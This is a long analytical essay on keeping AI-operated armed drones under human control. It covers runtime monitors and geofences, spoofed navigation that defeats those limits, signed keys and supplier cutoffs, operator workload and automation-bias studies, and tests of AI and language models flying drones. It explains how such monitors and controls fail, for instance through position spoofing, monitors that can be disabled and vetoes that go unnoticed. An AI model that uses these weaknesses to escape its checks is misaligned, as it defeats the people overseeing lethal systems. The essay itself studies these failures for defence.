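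In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times by radio to recover. The orders reached the cockpit, but the student was unconscious and could not act on them. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so they may differ because they were made at different times.

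The designers of the ground-collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. So the designers had pilots dive at the ground and measured when they felt they had to recover. They then set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

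On a drone with an AI operator, some of those choices should be reversed. The AI must not be able to turn the monitor off. The monitor can also step in earlier because there is no pilot to annoy, although a commander who loses too many attacks to false alarms may have it disabled before launch. Auto GCAS does nothing if a system it depends on has failed. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but on a drone out of contact it would leave the AI with no check at all, so a failed monitor should end the AI's authority to attack.

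The US Air Force has used a similar switch with an AI. In late 2022 it let AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, while a system from the late 1990s checked more than 200 limits, The Air Current reported. If the aircraft neared a limit, the system disconnected the AI, steadied the aircraft and gave control to a safety pilot. Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, but left the old safety system alone. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the pilots on board never had to take over during two weeks of mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. That result is encouraging about the AI, but it is weak evidence about the switch, which was hardly needed. The switch also relied on having a pilot in the cockpit, which no drone has.

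A later trial on the same aircraft tested the limits directly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to one at the limit, where the backup, a level 180-degree turn, has full control. Over five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to break a geofence, an altitude floor and ceiling, and limits on g-force. The system passed all 14 tests. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight lag, so a designer should set a limit a little inside the one that matters. The filter would treat an AI's commands in the same way as the test pilot's. The same group had earlier used the method to stop a quadcopter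 flying at over 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a fence.

Limits can also conflict. Engineers often give each limit its own monitor, which makes testing easier. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a neural-network controller with separate monitors for the geofence, collisions and the aircraft's flight envelope. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that if an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross its geofence, such a system might avoid the ground first and cross the fence. Whoever ranks the limits should therefore know what lies beyond the fence.

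### What the limits depend on

If a drone miscalculates its position, its monitor will enforce the geofence in the wrong place. Suppose an enemy broadcasts false satellite navigation signals that shift the drone's calculated position by three kilometres. The drone will then stay inside a square that doesn't overlap the intended one, and every check on board will show that it is where it should be. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a stored terrain map, so it too depends on a correct position.

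Plain GPS jamming is easier to deal with, because the drone can detect that the signal has gone. It can then estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows with distance. If the error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, it reaches 200 metres after 10 kilometres. To be sure of staying inside the fence, the drone must then keep 200 metres away from it on every side, which shrinks the usable area from four square kilometres to about 2.6, and to nothing after 50 kilometres of flight as the error grows. The monitor should therefore treat an unknown position as a breach, and bring the drone down or make the warhead safe. Matching the camera picture to stored maps, as some Ukrainian drones do, can correct the error if the ground has recognisable features.

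Landing also carries risks. When a drone loses both GPS and its control link, DroneUp's procedure is to land, but the manual warns that the drone may drift with the wind and injure someone.

Limits on target type are harder to enforce than a boundary, because runtime assurance needs a limit that the monitor can measure. The monitor can measure position, height and speed, but even software that can tell a tank from a person can't reliably tell whether a man with a bag is a soldier. A drone that may attack only tanks is therefore much more tightly limited than one that may attack people or trucks. Even so, that limit would still allow it to attack a tank whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

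Researchers have begun to extend the idea from steering to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a complex detection system with a simpler, verifiable one. That could help a vehicle avoid an obstacle its main software has missed. It would do little for choosing targets, because nobody yet has a simple, verifiable way to recognise a civilian.

### Controls outside the aircraft

Every armed drone depends on people who charge it, fit the warhead and launch it. An AI operator at K-2's control station could send stick commands, but a crew more than 200 kilometres away would still have to launch the drone. The crew can refuse to launch a drone with the wrong settings, or launch it unarmed. The crew's control ends at launch, or much earlier if armed drones are stored in a container that opens by remote command. In that case, its control ends when it closes the container, perhaps weeks before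 the attack.

Software keys can give other people similar control. A force can build its drones to accept only updates with a valid digital signature, and to start only with a key that expires after a day or a single flight. Withholding the next key grounds the fleet without anyone having to contact a drone in flight. But whoever can sign updates can also widen a geofence or add a target type, so the force has to guard changes to the limits as carefully as it guards the weapons.

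Suppliers have used their power to cut off service in this war. By the end of January 2026, Russia was fitting Starlink terminals to strike drones, which made the drones hard to jam and let pilots steer them far behind the front. SpaceX, working with Ukraine, first cut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour. Ukraine then announced a whitelist, under which every unregistered terminal would lose service, The Insider reported. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. According to blue News, Russia's defence ministry claimed that two weeks without Starlink had made no difference to its drone troops, but Russian military bloggers complained of massive outages. Their complaints make the ministry's claim hard to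 believe.

If a supplier cuts off a drone's connection, the effect on the drone is the same as jamming. This ends the attack if someone has to steer the drone all the way to its target, but if the drone can finish on its own, the only effect may be that no one can call off the attack.

The makers of AI models can also set limits, and in 2026 a dispute over such limits put Anthropic, an American AI company, in court with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to lift its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of citizens, arguing that current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. In February the government declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled over the summer that the government had acted illegally.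 On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, reviewing a parallel designation under a different rule, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse authorised military work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

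The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but treated its power to restrict the model as the risk. Any army would worry about a company that could disable its equipment in wartime. A supplier's refusal also achieves little if the customer can go elsewhere, as the dispute showed when the Pentagon began removing Claude from its work. A company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers at any time, but it has no control over a copy on a drone's onboard chip unless that copy needs a new key from the company to keep running.

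If everything else fails, someone can still try to bring the drone down with guns, nets or an interceptor. These don't rely on the drone's own systems, so they can work even if its software has frozen or an enemy has captured its cryptographic keys. Jamming is the cheapest defence, but it won't stop a drone that navigates by camera and needs no data link, so the defenders have to bring it down physically.

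A unit launching such drones could keep interceptors between its own troops and the area of attack, in case a drone turns back. The defenders would have to notice the drone, identify it as the faulty one and hit it in the minutes or seconds left. Even if they succeeded, debris would fall to the ground. A village on the far side of the front may have no air defences.

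## How many drones one person can supervise

Limits set before launch work even when no one is watching, but approvals, vetoes and recalls take up an operator's time, and an operator with several drones has less time for each one. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood define a team's fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once.

### The standard estimate

A drone that can manage by itself for a while leaves its operator free to attend to others. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to in the meantime. Adding back the original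 robot gives the standard estimate:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention after every 60 seconds on its own. The operator can attend to four other drones in those 60 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same figure from the share of attention that each robot needs. Here each drone needs 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth, so five drones take up all the operator's time.

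That leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three drones would keep the operator in the example busy 60 per cent of the time and four would take 80 per cent, so a cautious commander would assign only three.

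Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting to the formula. A drone in trouble may have to wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds, the number falls from five to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell meant this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a person could really handle.

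Researchers disagree about whether the basic estimate is too high. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, mathematically and in simulations, that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out. But the simulated robots were surveying an area, so having to wait for the operator only meant they got less done. An armed drone may be flying towards a target with nobody watching it while it waits.

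Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common formulas and found that both overestimated fan-out. They attribute this to operators acting on their own guess of how long a robot can cope alone. If the operator in the example is nervous and checks each drone after 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 30 ÷ 15 + 1 = 3, even though the drones can cope for just as long as before. An operator who guesses 90 seconds leaves each drone in trouble for 30 seconds.

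Interaction time also tends to rise as the team grows, because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that returns diminished after about eight robots in a simulated search by Olsen and Wood.

### When several drones need a decision at once

The formula assumes identical drones that need help in turn. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues offer a stricter test: the operator must be able to leave each robot alone long enough to attend to all the others. Suppose four drones are cruising and a fifth has begun a dive that will last 20 seconds. The other four need a total of 60 seconds of attention, so the team fails the test as soon as the dive begins.

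An operator whose average workload is low can also miss deadlines when decisions overlap. Suppose five drones each attack once, at random moments within ten minutes. For each attack, the operator has 20 seconds to decide and needs 15. The operator is busy for only 75 of the 600 seconds, but if two attacks begin less than 10 seconds apart, the second decision comes too late. The chance of that happening at least once is about 29 per cent.

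A unit has good reason to send its drones in together to overwhelm the defenders, so real attacks probably won't be spread out at random. If all five drones dive at once, the operator has time to decide about only one. The other four hold off if they need approval, but if the operator can only veto attacks, they strike targets the operator hasn't examined. Switching from approval to veto to relieve an overworked operator therefore means that drones attack whenever the operator doesn't decide in time.

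To test how well people keep up, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, nine of them serving or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions. Each person used one of four versions of the control software. The simplest showed a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

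The operators lost far more time by not noticing problems (an average of 264 seconds per delay) than by being busy while drones waited in a queue (35 seconds). Adding all the delays to the formula cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The 36 per cent cut was for the most automated version, whose users still had to replan routes and judge whether each attack was appropriate. This is worrying because operators can't use a veto when they don't notice the reason for it.

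One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, too few to tell reliably which design is best, but the experiment shows that helpful software can draw attention away from the drones.

### Giving orders to a swarm

A person can avoid the queue by commanding many drones as a group. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) describes a swarm as drones that each follow fairly simple local rules and together behave in complex ways. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found that some group tasks have no plateau like the one at eight robots. The operator's workload then depends on the number of orders, and 20 drones may need no more orders than five drones do.

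But a group order changes what the person decides. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones against military trucks on a stretch of road. If approving each attack took 15 seconds, approving all 20 would take five minutes. With a group order, the commander chooses the road, the type of vehicle, the number of drones and a time limit, and software assigns drones to vehicles. The commander no longer judges individual vehicles, but accepts in advance an attack on whatever the software classifies as a military truck there, as when a single drone searches an area.

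Stopping a group attack is also harder to get right. Vetoing a whole swarm of 20 drones is quick, but it calls off 19 valid attacks to prevent one bad one, so an operator may hesitate to do it. To stop a single drone, the operator first has to find it. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that a person can typically take in between five and nine things at once. The paper describes an interface for commanding robots at different levels of detail, and armed swarms would need something similar.

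Operators of large swarms work from combined displays rather than many separate video feeds. Longo, who writes mainly about disaster response, warns that software has already filtered, merged and ranked what these displays show. If the software mislabels a bus as a truck, the operator sees a truck symbol. A claim that one person can control 100 drones therefore means little without an account of what that person sees and decides.

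### Boredom and confusing controls

Reducing the workload doesn't automatically make people better supervisors. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who co-wrote the 2008 study, spent time with drone crews in their control trailers. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reports her view that monitoring many drones can overwhelm an operator, but that people get bored and less alert when little is happening. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she reported a small experiment in which supervising an automated drone worked well in normal conditions. Supervising could slow people down in a simulated accident, though they did no worse than with manual control.

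A confusing control station can make even an alert operator do the wrong thing. Cummings described a crew that shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. She also warns of mode confusion, in which an operator thinks a machine is in a different mode than it is, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. She considers it a factor in a recent crash of an autonomous shuttle bus in Orlando. An approval screen that switches from one drone to the next just as the operator presses the button could cause the same kind of error.

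The best-known failures of supervision in air defence happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The batteries could detect, classify and engage targets largely automatically. On 23 March, one mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars, and killed both crew. On 2 April, another mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. The batteries' human operators had been trained to trust the software and had very little time to question it.

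In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended that operators take a larger part in running the Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, still use Army and Navy air defence incidents as one of three case studies. They argue that training, design and organisational processes can reduce automation bias. The Patriot cases show that a nominal human check can fail badly, but we can't infer from them how often operators of today's systems would fail.

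### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

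Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

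In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made little difference to the public.

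Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to count people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. They write that they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their analysis includes 516 trials. That is nearly every trial with AI advice in the easier rounds, since 236 cadets with five such rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524.

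The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. Cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers surveyed the public three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Participants in the experiment also had an easier task than operators at a control station might. They formed their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator approving attacks may see the software's box around the target first. The experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act when the software raises no alarm, which is the error that matters most for someone who can only veto. Better software could make that error more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found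 people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,015 participants and a replica of a real AI targeting system, in which Israeli military personnel tended to distrust the AI. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The Australian Army Research Centre similarly concluded from simulations of lethal-force decisions that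 people may ignore an AI tool's data entirely.

People may behave differently in a long campaign than in an experiment. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quoted the Israeli paper's reference to reports about Lavender, a system used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters. Many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of such hurried approvals were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

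The experiments are good evidence that people don't always rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. But they tested judgement on individual cases, not supervision of several aircraft at once, so they give much less reason to trust an operator with many drones.

### Whether an approval button proves control

In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. She said the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it.

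Her argument follows from the four conditions of control. A working button shows that a command can reach the drone, and perhaps that the drone will obey, but not that the operator had enough information or time. An operator who studied each target for a minute and one who pressed "approve" out of habit could leave the same list of approvals in the log.

Better interfaces might restore the operator's judgement. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* describes an earlier experiment in which people performed better when robots signalled that they needed help. But they did worse when the display showed one request at a time than when it showed the whole queue. A designer who reduces the screen to a single target and a single button may therefore be hiding what the operator needs to decide which drone to attend to first.

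Explanations may also help, but the Israeli result is ambiguous. More detail made people as willing to act on the AI's information as on a human officer's, which is an improvement only if that trust is warranted. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

The difference between the cadets and the public suggests that training helps, and the Patriot review identified poor training as part of the problem. At the hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces and special courses for people who work on targeting. He pointed out that statistical AI can produce very different outputs when its inputs change slightly, so experience with ordinary software doesn't prepare an operator for its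 mistakes.

Giving operators fewer but larger decisions is the most promising remedy for overload but also the least tested. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that might identify 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. Examining 50 targets for ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. A force that wants proper scrutiny must add reviewers, attack fewer targets or approve targets in groups. A commander could spend an hour on one decision about a small area that scouts have just checked, and might judge it better than 50 targets approved in a hurry. But a mistake would affect every drone sent there, and none of these experiments tested whether people make such decisions well.

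A force could measure how reliable its operators' approvals are by planting wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the operators catch. Suppose the software is wrong about one target in 100. If operators miss 8 per cent of those errors, close to the cadets' rate, about one approved attack in 1,250 would be a mistake. If overloaded operators miss half, it would be about one in 200. At 50 recommendations a day, the first rate would mean a mistaken attack every 25 days and the second one every four days. Mysyshyn asked for similar tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt the system.

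Results from exercises would still need checking against what happens in war. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another witness, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. In May the Pentagon's inspector general had found that a platform for managing data on civilian harm was no longer funded. According to US military investigators, American forces probably carried out the missile strike in February that killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped select the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by the time of the hearing.

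## Whether an AI can operate any drone that a person can operate remotely

A force that can't find enough attentive operators might give their job to software as well. A short argument suggests that it could do this with any remotely operated drone:

1. A remote pilot receives only data and sends only data.
2. An AI can interpret those data and choose commands at least as well and as fast as the pilot.
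3. The AI has access to the link.

If all three premises are true, the AI can operate the drone as the pilot can.

This three-step version is a reconstruction, but engineers have stated part of it as a goal. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, set out to build one interface that would let "any LLM" command any drone that uses MAVLink. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and MAVLink is the message format in which the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, take commands. Millions of aircraft use those autopilots, so a single adapter can let an AI send commands to a great many drones, though it doesn't ensure that the commands are good.

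The first premise is nearly true. A pilot on the ground lacks the smells and vibrations of a cockpit, but much of what the pilot knows comes from sources other than the drone. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone, told CSIS that before each mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the target, the air defences and the flight minute by minute. Lipa had a navigator beside him with a map. An AI could use all of this information too, but someone would have to supply it, and an AI that received only the video would know less than the pilot did.

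If the argument is sound, a rule that drones must stay remotely operated guarantees only a link to an operator, which could be an AI. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. That figure would be the same if an AI operated every one of them by cable, and the steady video would help the AI at least as much as it helps a person.

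### Races against human champions

Researchers have tested the second premise most thoroughly for flying skill. At the first international contest for autonomous racing drones, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking pace. By 2019 the best drone averaged 6.8 metres per second, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *MonoRace* and describe the Delft University of Technology drone that won in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

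In 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, became the first to beat human champions, winning several head-to-head heats indoors and setting the fastest time. The team published the result in Nature in 2023. Heise's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race* notes that the Zurich researchers had chosen the hardware and the course themselves. They had also trained part of Swift's software with motion capture, a system of cameras around the arena that measures a drone's exact position. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that autonomous drones using motion capture were significantly faster than three of the world's best pilots at a Zurich event in 2022.

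In Abu Dhabi the organisers supplied the drones, set the track and banned all outside aids. The drones flew two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall of 100 by 30 metres. Each AI drone had one forward-looking camera and an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* compares the use of a single forward-looking camera to the way human pilots fly. The Delft drone reached about 100 kilometres per hour and knocked out three former world champions in a row.

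The Delft drone's margin of victory is harder to judge. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, but the results list no time for either opponent, and none for either side in the final. One of the three pilots, Killian, managed 19.71 seconds in the race for third place, so the Delft drone was clearly fast. But human pilots eliminated three other AI teams. Flying faster also made the Delft software less reliable. The version that won the separate time trial for AI teams completed five of its seven flights, while a much slower version completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights.

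Results since then don't all favour the AI. In a table in *On Your Own* (2025), a study of racing in arenas without tracking equipment, the human pilot seems to have been faster, at 5.04 seconds against the AI's 5.60.

The best AI can therefore outfly champions on a course it has prepared for. But a remote pilot sees delayed video and moves two sticks, while the Delft drone's software ran on board, read the inertial sensor at least 1,000 times a second and sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Swift's setup was closer to a remote pilot's, because it issued the same kind of commands (total thrust and rates of rotation), but it too used onboard sensors. The races are good evidence that an AI on the aircraft can beat a person on the ground, but they don't show that it would win using only a remote pilot's video and controls.

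Evidence from fighter aircraft is more limited. The X-62A's safety pilots never had to take over from the AI during its mock dogfights, but that doesn't show whether the AI fought better than a human pilot would have. The AI was also on board and used the aircraft's own sensors, so it didn't depend on a remote link that could be lost.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS reported that onboard guidance for the final approach raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, including firms that make such software, and not from a trial. Several interviewees agreed on them. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, but its ranges imply a gain of three and a half to eight times.

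The software's advantage also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Against a skilled pilot, the advantage shrinks to between 1.4 and 2.7 times. CSIS also reports that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. This is much the same claim, because at a 10–20 per cent success rate one hit takes five to ten drones on average. Success here means hitting the tank or trench, though not necessarily its weakest point.

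An official trial has since provided some stronger evidence. In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reported results from Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The target was a lightly armoured vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. Seven companies had up to three attempts each to make the two hits needed to pass, and six passed.

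That makes at most 21 flights, and the pass mark is lenient. A guidance module that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time would pass nine times out of ten. RBC-Ukraine's account mentions neither jamming nor human pilots flying the same course for comparison. The ministry also claims that AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold this year, but that figure measures how often units use the software, not how often it hits.

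Terminal guidance probably does raise hit rates as reported, since units have adopted it widely, but this gives little support to the argument that an AI can operate a drone through the same interface as a person. According to CSIS, pilots miss partly because their signal arrives two or three seconds late and because Russian jammers cut it off 200 to 300 metres from valuable targets. Terminal guidance avoids both problems, but an AI at the control station would not, so the hit rates are a reason to put AI on the aircraft.

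### Language models as drone pilots

Racing and guidance software each do one narrow job. A language model can take an order in ordinary words and work out the steps, which is closer to what a commander expects of an operator.

Using AI models to navigate drones worked rather badly in mid-2025. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) paired models that gave navigation commands with models that checked the camera picture for an object. The best pair completed 40 per cent of its missions. Some flights failed even though every command was valid and the object recognition was perfect, because the drone stopped short of or overshot a target zone half a metre in radius.

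Ramos Silva and Burke got much better results in 2026, with an easier division of labour. They gave 11 model configurations plain-English requests, such as flying a square with 60-metre sides, and ran each mission five times in simulation on both ArduPilot and PX4, for 863 scored trials in the main set. Eight of the 11 completed at least 90 per cent of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven on PX4, excluding the two safety missions. On real quadcopters in a netted cage, models from five companies flew a mission that was new to them and succeeded in all ten flights. A human safety pilot stood by with a radio override.

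In these tests, the autopilot flew the drone and the models gave it destinations. A fixed script with no AI passed all eight missions it could run, so the models mainly added the ability to interpret requests. They did poorly at anything that involved waiting. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 simulated flights. The hovers lasted from 1 to 27 seconds because the models have no clock. When a model had to supervise a long survey flight, six of nine trials failed.

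*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closest to giving an AI the role of a drone's remote pilot. Each model received the drone's camera image and an instruction such as "go to the black chair". At each step it picked a point to fly towards, turned the drone, paused to think or declared that it had arrived. A flight succeeded if the model declared arrival when the target was close and in view. Ten models each made 160 simulated flights, and five of them then flew DJI Tellos, small consumer drones. The table leaves out one of these five, an untrained version of the small model in the last row, which never succeeded.

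| Model | Delay per step | Success in simulation | Real flights, still target | Real flights, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 64% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 46% | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 21% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, trained on drone data | 0.6 s | 31% | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The large models recognised moving targets but reacted too slowly to keep up with them, even though the targets in the simulator moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. On the real drones, the video and command links added delay. The small model, which the researchers had trained on drone actions inferred from public photographs, was much less capable in general but decided several times faster. Each score comes from only ten flights, so the exact figures mean little, but the best model's drop from nine successes to none is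 hard to attribute to chance.

The models had a similar fan-out problem. When Gemini 3.7 Flash steered four simulated drones by itself, each round of commands took about seven seconds, and it succeeded in half of its 30 missions. When it gave written orders to four copies of another model, each flying one drone, it succeeded in 93 per cent. On the hardest missions, the drones had to read three numbered signs, and the commanding model had to add up the numbers and send a drone down the corridor marked with the total. With two real drones, it did this in five of six attempts.

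Park and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with human pilots. A person with a little practice could presumably fly a Tello to a chair almost every time, so the second premise was probably still false for the models they tested on this kind of task. Progress since 2025 has been fast enough that it may not stay false.

### Judging what a target is

Flying a drone to a black chair doesn't involve deciding whether anyone should attack it. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, separated these two kinds of task long before the current models existed. She ranked human behaviour by how much uncertainty it involves. Flying an aircraft is a skill in which the pilot repeatedly corrects the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended states. Skills like this are the easiest to automate because mathematics describes such a loop well. Procedures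 such as checklists are the next easiest. The hardest tasks are those where no rule clearly fits, as when an airline captain lost both engines over New York in 2009 and chose to land on the Hudson River.

Cummings thought an autonomous drone could plausibly hit a fixed target on a military base, but she didn't think it could tell from live video that it had found a particular person and that a weapon would kill nobody else. Part of her evidence is now out of date. She cited a program that named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing from 22,000 categories, and software in ordinary use now does far better. A model that can read the numbers on three signs, add them up and send a drone to the answer is also doing more than matching patterns to a list.

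Her distinction still holds, though. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN in 2026 that AI on drones compares the camera image with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. He was describing small onboard programs. A large model at a control station could use far more information, including intelligence reports and the rules of engagement. But in the tests described here, someone had always named the target in advance (a gate, a chair or an armoured vehicle). None of the tests measured whether an AI can tell a soldier from a farmer on grainy thermal video.

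The second premise only requires the AI to match a person, and people aren't very good at identifying targets either. The Patriot crews and the crew of the Vincennes killed people they should have recognised as friendly or civilian. A fair test would give trained officers and an AI the same recordings, background information and time limit, then count the wrong attacks each makes. Until someone publishes such a test, a force that lets an AI choose targets because of its racing results or hit rates is relying on evidence about a different task.

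### Who gives the AI access

The third premise is about permission. The organisation that owns a drone decides whether to connect an AI to the drone's control station and which commands the drone will accept from the AI. Authentication and encryption are meant to keep out any other person or machine. If these protections work, even an AI that flies well cannot control a drone that nobody has connected it to.

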